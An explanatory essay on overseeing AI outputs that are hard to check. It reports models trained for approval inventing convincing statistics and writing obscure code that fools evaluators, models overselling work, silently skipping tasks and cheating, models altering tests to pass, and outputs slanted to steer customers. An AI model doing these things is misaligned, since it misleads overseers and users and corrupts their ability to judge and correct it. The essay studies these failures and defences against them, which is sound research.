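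In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A person with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and a person had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python well. An answer key and a larger set of tests determined which outputs were correct.

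The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

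| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

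Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-accept rate rose by between 50% and 62% of its original value, with no clear difference between reading and programming.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs often passed those tests. One passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

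These results have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the general reward model in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults in the original code. The code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

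When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. Reward and accuracy now rose together, so the sign of exploitation disappeared.

The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers cut the stories again but kept their other changes, they still found no exploitation, though the model learned little. They also counted exploitation only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. They would not have counted a model that became more persuasive with no change in accuracy, which is close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported.

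The second team did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming training. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since people who are short of time can't check a long text either.

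The reading result is best taken as an example of what training can do when neither the model nor its grader has enough information to find the right answer. A grader can lack information on any kind of task. The similar increases in reading and programming are weak evidence that exploitation is equally common in both, because each experiment had faults that could have inflated its result. Both tasks also had an answer key, which let the researchers count false accepts.

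*Machine Bullshit* (2025) covers answers that are more open-ended. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Training for approval can evidently make open-ended answers both more misleading and more highly rated, but the experiment had no exacting task for comparison.

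### One researcher's experience with harder work

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, informally compared the two kinds of work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Redwood published in April 2026. He reports that models often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks other than ordinary software engineering, and tasks that a program can't easily check. The models also often cheated, without making this clear, on very difficult tasks that they worked on for a long time without supervision.

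For example, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper's results. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. It tended to skip the parts where it was more likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily tell. When he asked such a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

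Greenblatt's account is based on one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and partly on other people's impressions. He notes that his unusual use of the models probably makes these problems more common or more visible. He found Opus 4.6 somewhat better than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released several newer models.

He noticed more overselling in work that was hard to check, even though overselling is harder to notice there. But hard-to-check tasks were often also larger and more difficult, and models cheat more on difficult coding tasks too. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of ease of checking would require comparing equally difficult tasks that differ only in how easily a program can check them.

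His experience with AI reviewers suggests that $d$ can be low even when a reviewer is looking for problems. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he didn't tell them what kind to look for, and even when he did, they sometimes believed a confident write-up. Some of the runs that achieved least looked best, because the AI had cheated and exaggerated its results. A developer who ranked runs by such reviews could choose runs in which the AI cheated.

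### Why the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that we should expect this from training on human approval. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging what research results imply. Training discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves, or even rewards, those they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them, even if there is no intent to deceive.

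Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 research reports, 100 contain an obvious error and another 100 contain a subtle one. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 100 of the 200. Suppose training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often the reviewer catches it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an obvious error | 100 | 10 |
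| Reports with a subtle error | 100 | 90 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 100 | 18 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 100 | 82 |

Training halves the number of errors in the reports, but the reviewer now catches 82% fewer errors and may conclude that the model has improved by that much. The reviewer missed half of the errors before training and misses more than four fifths afterwards. Training could also turn out worse than in this example, which assumes that no subtle error ever earns a higher reward than a correct report.

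Selection works the same way on code, where the bugs that survive are the ones the tests don't cover. But a hidden bug may later crash the program or give a customer the wrong bill, and somebody can then add a test. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of iteration corrects errors in most fields, including much of science. They worry about research into whether an advanced AI system is safe, where the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

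AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones for other reasons too. Models may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, a model might name a file `scheming_test.py` in an experiment testing whether another model is scheming, and the other model could infer from the filename that it is being tested. Some AI research may also rest on arguments that people can't follow.

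The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about a kind of research that is only beginning. It also depends on how much of a model's training rewards human approval and how much rewards measurable results.

### Do small judgements matter?

Jan Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because it will be in their own area of expertise. He also thinks much of alignment research already has measures of progress. For the rest, developers could write a rubric, train against it and revise it until it is hard to exploit. They could also let models try many ideas, filter the results, and have the models replicate the most interesting findings many times.

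Replication would expose results that were due to chance, but it would be less likely to expose a mistake that every copy of a model makes. Developers can revise a rubric only after noticing that a model has exploited it.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, commented under Leike's post with a related objection, which also appears in Pfau's *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. Pfau argues that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model or a few similar ones would lose that protection. An overseer also can't set the fuzzy judgements aside and check them separately, because they occur throughout apparently crisp work. A model that writes the code for an experiment also decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention, and checking all of these choices would take too much work.

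Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and adjust the models' instructions. He thought most of the small judgements arguably don't matter much. He also called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points in the plan to automate alignment research, and said he wanted more people to work on it.

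Pfau replied that the two probably agreed on a lot, but that models may become too good in ways people can't understand. If a model had read and produced far more research than any person, it could develop a sense of which ideas are promising without being able to explain it. Its overseers would then have to trust that sense or give up much of the benefit of using the model.

Small judgements can add up to a large effect if they lean the same way. An analysis might involve 100 minor choices, each of which moves the result up or down by one unit. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about 10 units, the square root of 100. If every choice favours the result that the model predicts a reviewer will like, the total is 100. If 60 choices go one way and 40 the other, the result still moves by 20. Leike's view of the individual choices is therefore compatible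 with Pfau's view of their combined effect.

The same is true of separate pieces of evidence. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of pointing to the wrong conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than half are wrong is about one in 7,000. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is one in ten. A reviewer who reads the experiments separately could find each one sound and its stated uncertainty accurate, and still be far too confident about what they show together.

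### A slant among acceptable outputs

A model can also consistently favor one option even when each of its outputs is acceptable. For example, a travel assistant may often have to choose between two equally good hotels, one of which belongs to a particular chain. A grader should accept any single recommendation of the chain. But if the assistant recommends the chain nine times out of ten, it is steering customers, and checking recommendations one at a time won't reveal this.

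The overseer has to count across many outputs. If the assistant should choose the chain half of the time and really chooses it with a probability of $0.5 + \delta$, the number of recommendations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the slant, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 recommendations, and detecting a 52% preference takes about 5,000. A company that handles millions of bookings could profit from a slant that no individual customer could demonstrate.

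The count is useful only if the overseer knows what an unslanted model would do, because the chain may really be better in most cities. The overseer can test for this by swapping the names of the two hotels and leaving their prices, locations and reviews unchanged. If the model still recommends the same name, it has a preference that the facts don't explain.

Chandna and colleagues found the faults in the reading experiment by noticing this kind of slant. Their trained models had learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's model had chosen B in 88.5% of cases even before reward training, which that team hadn't known. Each answer looked ordinary by itself, and about half would have been correct. Only the tally looked suspicious, and it led Chandna's team to examine the code and discover the shortened stories.

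Those models were often wrong, so an answer key would at least have revealed their low accuracy. A slant among correct outputs would not lower accuracy. Such a slant can occur in exacting tasks too. If a programmer asks for an application that stores files online, several companies' services may be suitable, and a model could favour one company while still writing programs that pass every test.

A model answering "What is 17 times 23?" has no such freedom, since the only correct answer is 391. The more the acceptable outputs differ in ways that somebody cares about, the more a model can influence the world without producing an unacceptable one. In this respect, having many acceptable outputs makes oversight harder, for code as well as for advice.

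### Planting flaws to test the grader

In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described a way to measure how often a grader misses flaws on hard tasks, where overseers don't know where the flaws are. He credited the method to a colleague. Someone takes a real request and response, then makes a second version of the response with a flaw added. Overseers need to know only that the altered version is worse, not whether the original is perfect.

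Each evaluator sees either the original response or the altered one, chosen at random, and judges whether it contains the planted flaw. Some evaluators work alone, and others have help, such as a list of criticisms written by an AI system. The help is useful if the evaluators who have it find more of the planted flaws.

Leike described an earlier study that used this approach with summaries. People who could read criticisms written by a model found more flaws in summaries by AI systems, in summaries by people, and in human summaries with a flaw added on purpose. Researchers can also use planted flaws to estimate $d$, the detection rate, which counts of known cases don't include. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted flaws and find real flaws in 14% of ordinary reports, the true share of flawed reports is about 14%/0.7, or 20%.

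That estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. An audience member at the talk suggested that evaluators might notice the alteration itself, such as a change of style mid-paragraph, without understanding the flaw. Leike agreed that planted flaws should resemble natural ones and that this could be difficult. An AI assistant might also recognise the kind of flaw that AI systems add when asked to. People tend to plant flaws that are too easy to find, so Leike suggested using AI systems to write subtler ones, or having people plant many and keeping only those that other people miss.

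Training makes the assumption less safe, because it changes which flaws remain. In the first reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators rejected 59% of the original model's wrong answers but only 35% of the trained model's. Applying the first rate to the trained model would have underestimated its number of wrong answers by about 40%. The experiment had faults, but it is still sensible for overseers to plant flaws taken from the current model's own mistakes and to remeasure the detection rate as training continues.

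Rajan's audit of coding tests applied much the same idea to a different grader. Rajan could confirm that a patch was flawed by running it beside a known solution. Essays can't be checked this way, and if an editor deletes a paragraph to make one worse, some readers may prefer the shorter version.

The easiest flaws to plant convincingly in open-ended work are therefore in its exacting parts. A researcher can reverse a sign in a calculation, swap the labels on two groups of patients or attribute a quotation to the wrong person, and see whether a reviewer notices. But researchers can't deliberately plant a mistake that everyone in their field still believes is true. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist testing a journal's reviewers might have altered a measurement of the aether, but wouldn't have recognized the aether itself as a mistake.

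## Can a task be reshaped so that its outputs are easier to check?

Developers can make an AI system's outputs easier to check by changing what they ask of it. They can restrict the form of an output, just as some websites accept Markdown instead of HTML. They can also break a request into narrower questions, revise the grader as the model learns, or reward outputs that resemble good examples. These changes usually mean that some good outputs fail the check, or that the result depends on another model's judgement.

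### Asking for a form that people can check

A reviewer who can't follow a fast but intricate sorting program can ask for a simpler one, though it will run more slowly. A reader who asks for a source beside every factual claim only has to decide whether the source supports the claim, but the model then has to leave out anything true that nobody has written down. An overseer can also ask the model to show its working, which helps only if the working is clear.

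Training can make a model's working less clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. The model solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

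The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to predict whether solutions are correct, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then writes new solutions. In its helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The next verifier trains on both kinds, so it learns to reject the kinds of wrong solutions that fooled the last one. An ideal verifier would accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one, even when the prover was trying to fool it.

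Over several rounds of training, which used no human judgements, people got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But they were correct less often than those of a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at 60% for the helpful solutions and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

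Whether greater legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm an accepted wrong solution does. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct solution, but also half of the wrong ones when they are hard to read and a tenth when they are easy to read. Out of 100 problems, the reviewer would accept 80 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones from the more accurate model, and 60 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones from the more legible model. The legible model is the better choice if an accepted wrong solution does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

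Kim and Lee found a way to avoid most of the accuracy lost when a model is trained to write checkable solutions. They first trained one model, the solver, only for correctness. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the same final answers. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9% right. A model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got only 22.3%. The translations generally became shorter and better structured, but the researchers didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They also suggest that the model trained in the ordinary game may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

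Greater accuracy doesn't automatically make a model's reasoning easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 12 models by how useful their written reasoning was to weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B was among the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Across the study, accuracy and usefulness had a modest negative correlation (−0.39).

Both prover-verifier games need training problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. The verifier's size also matters. In the 2024 experiments, a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Nobody knows in advance which size best stands in for a human reviewer on a new kind of task.

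### Turning "useful" into requirements

Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working from 14:05 to 14:52, and a manager asks a model to write a useful incident report. People could disagree about what makes a report useful, so the manager sets five requirements:

1. The report gives the start and end of the outage, to within a minute of the monitoring records.
2. Every statement about what happened cites a log entry or a message.
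3. The report names a cause and cites evidence for it.
4. It lists at least one follow-up action, with an owner and a date.
5. It has no more than 600 words.

Software can check the times, the length, the owner and the date, and whether each cited entry exists. An AI judge only has to decide whether the entries support the statements that cite them. These properties are much easier to check than usefulness, but the new grader makes mistakes of its own.

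| Report | Useful? | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the cause is still unknown and lists what engineers have ruled out | Yes | Fails | It names no cause |
| Includes an engineer's memory of an important phone call | Yes | Fails | There is no record to cite |
| Recommends no action, because the faulty system will be switched off next week | Yes | Fails | It lists no action |
| Blames a software update because it came two minutes before the outage | No | Passes | The judge accepts the timing as evidence |
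| Lists one action: "Sam to be more careful by 1 March" | No | Passes | The action has an owner and a date |
| Leaves out a warning that staff ignored at 11:00 | No | Passes | Everything it does include is true |

The manager could allow reports to give the cause as unknown, but then a model could pass without investigating. Adding requirements can also cause more useful reports to be rejected. If each of five requirements wrongly fails 5% of useful reports, and these errors are independent, about 23% of useful reports will fail at least one. Even a long list of requirements will miss the ignored warning unless somebody thinks to ask about earlier warnings.

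Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used this approach to train a model to build small web applications. They split each request into requirements that a grader could check separately, such as whether a panel opens after a click. The grader scored each application in stages. An application with an invalid format or faulty source code scored 0, and one that would fail when it ran scored 0.1. The rest scored between 0.2 and 1, depending on which requirements they met and how serious the failures were.

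Stages like these can stop a good average score from hiding a serious error. Under a similar rule, a report that cited invented log entries would score 0, however neat its list of actions. Splitting the request also shows where an output went wrong. When an application scored below its group's average, training tripled the weight on the code that seemed responsible for a failure.

The model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of such applications, rose by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%. Some of the gain may come from reward training in general. The method also needs people with relevant knowledge to help write the requirements. An AI model checked most of these requirements by reading the code and working out how the application would behave, so even the answer to "Does the panel open?" depended partly on that model's judgement.

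### Letting another model object

The hardest requirement in the incident report is the cause. The manager could split it up by asking whether the errors began after the software update, whether they stopped when engineers reversed it, and whether anything else changed at the same time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a training method called iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier questions like these into a training signal for the hard one. The manager can answer the first two questions from the records. The third is open-ended, and someone still has to judge how much the three answers prove together.

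In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a person or a weaker model judges who is right. The opponent of an answer chooses which smaller question the judge should look at. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the opponent repeatedly picks the half of the remaining steps that contains the error, ten choices narrow it down to a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge can decide even complex questions after inspecting very little of a debate. But the judge has to be able to evaluate the part that the debaters end up disputing, which is easier if they disagree about whether errors began before an update, which can be checked against a log, than if they disagree about whether a report is unfair to the engineer on duty.

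Recent experiments show that debate can help, but not reliably. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims. Human judges chose the correct one 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for an assigned claim, accuracy didn't improve. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so the rise shows that debate can correct people. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

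With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debaters can also win by manipulating the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an arbitrary trick may have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would push it towards the tricks that work.

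Much of the favourable evidence compares debate with a model that has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant chooses its own answer and is often right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) noted that no published test had shown human judges doing better with a method like debate than with a modern model that chose its own answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made this fairer comparison with AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. For the critic to help, it had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so the overseer could skip the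 rest of the debate. The researchers haven't tested whether this carries over to fuzzier tasks.

Debate may be more valuable in training, where a fixed judge faces a model that is learning the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics with a weaker AI judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the remaining share went to a critic, played by the same model. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

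| Grader during training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the weak judge and the answer key, but only because the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but also prevented the critic from making some useful arguments in full. The effect on open-ended work is harder to predict, because developers have no answer key they can use to detect that the critic is winning unfairly.

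### When the separate judgements share a mistake

Splitting a task into ten judgements, or giving one judgement to ten judges, runs into Pfau's objection that similar models make similar mistakes.

Measurements suggest that this is a serious problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries made up of repeated votes by one model. On one test, the errors of Qwen3 juries had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the votes always went wrong together. By a standard formula, $n$ judges whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ are worth

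$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.95, nine judges are worth about 1.05. Another family of models had correlations of around 0.7, which makes nine judges worth about 1.4. Juries that mixed different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern among different kinds of grader. It examined 83 cases in which a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an AI judge, was confidently wrong, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these cases could be errors in the reference labels, but asking more models is also a hard way to find that out.

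Human groups did better in the study by Carro and colleagues. A weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate, but no way of combining AI judges gave a significant improvement. For the incident report, ten AI judges might all accept that the update caused the outage because it came just before it. An engineer who remembers a similar outage that happened without an update would add more to the review than ten more AI judges.

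### Revising the grader as the model learns

A rubric that works at the start of training can stop working later. Once every draft of the incident report has the right times, checking them no longer helps the model improve, and the model may have learned to satisfy the other criteria with empty phrases. Rubric dropout can't add missing criteria, but two recent methods use a strong model to write new ones during training.

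In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) revised the whole grader every five training steps. GPT-5.4 checked recent outputs and their scores for a weakness in the grader, then proposed several repairs. A repair could change the criteria, how the grader scored them, or how it combined the scores. The system then scored the same outputs with the old and new versions, and kept the old one unless a repair did better. In one writing run, GPT-5.4 identified placeholder text and made-up detail in the outputs, and tightened three criteria to penalise them.

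The table compares a small model before training, after training with a fixed rubric for each request, and after training with EvoRS. The scores are averages from three AI judges.

| | Before training | Fixed rubrics | EvoRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing score | 54.9 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| Roleplay score | 60.9 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| Writing with signs of reward exploitation | 7.7% | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Roleplay with signs of reward exploitation | 6.1% | 8.5% | 5.3% |

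On writing tasks, the improvement over fixed rubrics was only half a point, but exploitation was less than half as common. The difference in quality was much larger on roleplay tasks. The timing of the revisions seems to matter, since the roleplay score was only 60.6 when the researchers used the final version of the grader from the start of a new run. Each writing step took about 21% longer than with fixed rubrics.

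In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed less at a time. A model wrote eight video scripts for each request, and a judge scored them against several criteria. A criterion on which all eight scripts got full marks had no effect on training. GPT-5.4 then replaced up to three such criteria with new ones based on differences between the scripts, and left the rest unchanged.

For one ghost story, all eight scripts included the elements the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained earlier events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for its clues. Another scored zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

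The method scored 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. New criteria that penalised flaws raised the score by 3.8 points, while those that rewarded good qualities raised it by 2.0. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that ordinary rubrics mostly reward answers for what they contain and seldom penalise errors. Five computer science students also compared 60 pairs of scripts. Most raters preferred the new method's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, with no clear preference in the other nine.

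Both methods depend heavily on AI judgement. In EvoRS, one model designs the grader, another applies it and three more measure the result. In RARE, GPT-5.4 both writes the new criteria and gives the final test scores, so a fault that it consistently misses would affect neither the criteria nor the scores. The students' preferences are some protection against this, but the students weren't professional screenwriters. For the incident report, a model designing the grader might add a criterion against vague actions such as "be more careful". But it wouldn't add one about the warning at 11:00 if nothing it had read mentioned warnings.

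### Rewarding a pass that looks normal

Where an exact test exists but is incomplete, human examples can supply some of what it leaves out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell a model's outputs from a set of demonstrations. The reward is

$$R = \text{pass} \times D$$

where "pass" is 1 or 0 and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the output is a demonstration. An output that passes in an unusual way therefore earns little. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a trick that becomes common also becomes easier to recognise.

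When cheating is easy, multiplying the test result by the discriminator's score works better than adding them. Suppose that two of eight attempts solve a problem honestly, five fail honestly and one passes the test by cheating. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the discriminator gives each honest attempt 0.5 and the cheating one 0.05. If the reward is the sum, the cheating attempt gets 1.05, which is 0.23 above the group's average, so training makes cheating more likely. If the reward is the product, it gets 0.05, which is 0.08 below the average, so training makes cheating less likely.

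The researchers tested this on the number game from *Countdown-Code*, in which a model can pass by changing the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them showed cheating. Models trained only to pass the test ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%, while the share of problems solved honestly rose from 20% to 60%.

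That is better than the theory predicts. An ideal discriminator returns

$$D = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

for outputs of a given kind, where $a$ is their share of the demonstrations and $b$ is their share of the model's passing outputs. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat and 10% of the model's passing outputs do too, $D$ is 0.5 for cheating and honest outputs alike, and the model has no reason to cheat less. The real rate may have been lower because the model's cheating looked different from o4-mini's. Developers shouldn't count on this when their own demonstrations contain cheating.

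The method also helped with qualities that tests miss. When models trained only on tests fixed bugs, they tended to rewrite whole programs. With the discriminator, a model fixed 65% of bugs, up from 50%, and its changes were about as small as human fixes. More than half of the stories by a model trained only to score well with an AI judge had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The discriminator kept the model's stories closer to the human mix. It can therefore reduce a slant that no single output would reveal, as long as the demonstrations don't share it.

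One drawback is that the training does less to encourage good solutions that people wouldn't have written. It can also be unstable, and developers have to choose what to give the discriminator as input. When given whole stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories kept growing and shrinking. Summaries of each story's plot, style and tone worked better.

The company could use its own past incident reports as demonstrations. The model would probably stop writing actions such as "be more careful" if the company's engineers never wrote them. But if past reports never mentioned warnings that staff had ignored, a report that mentioned them would look unusual and earn a lower reward.
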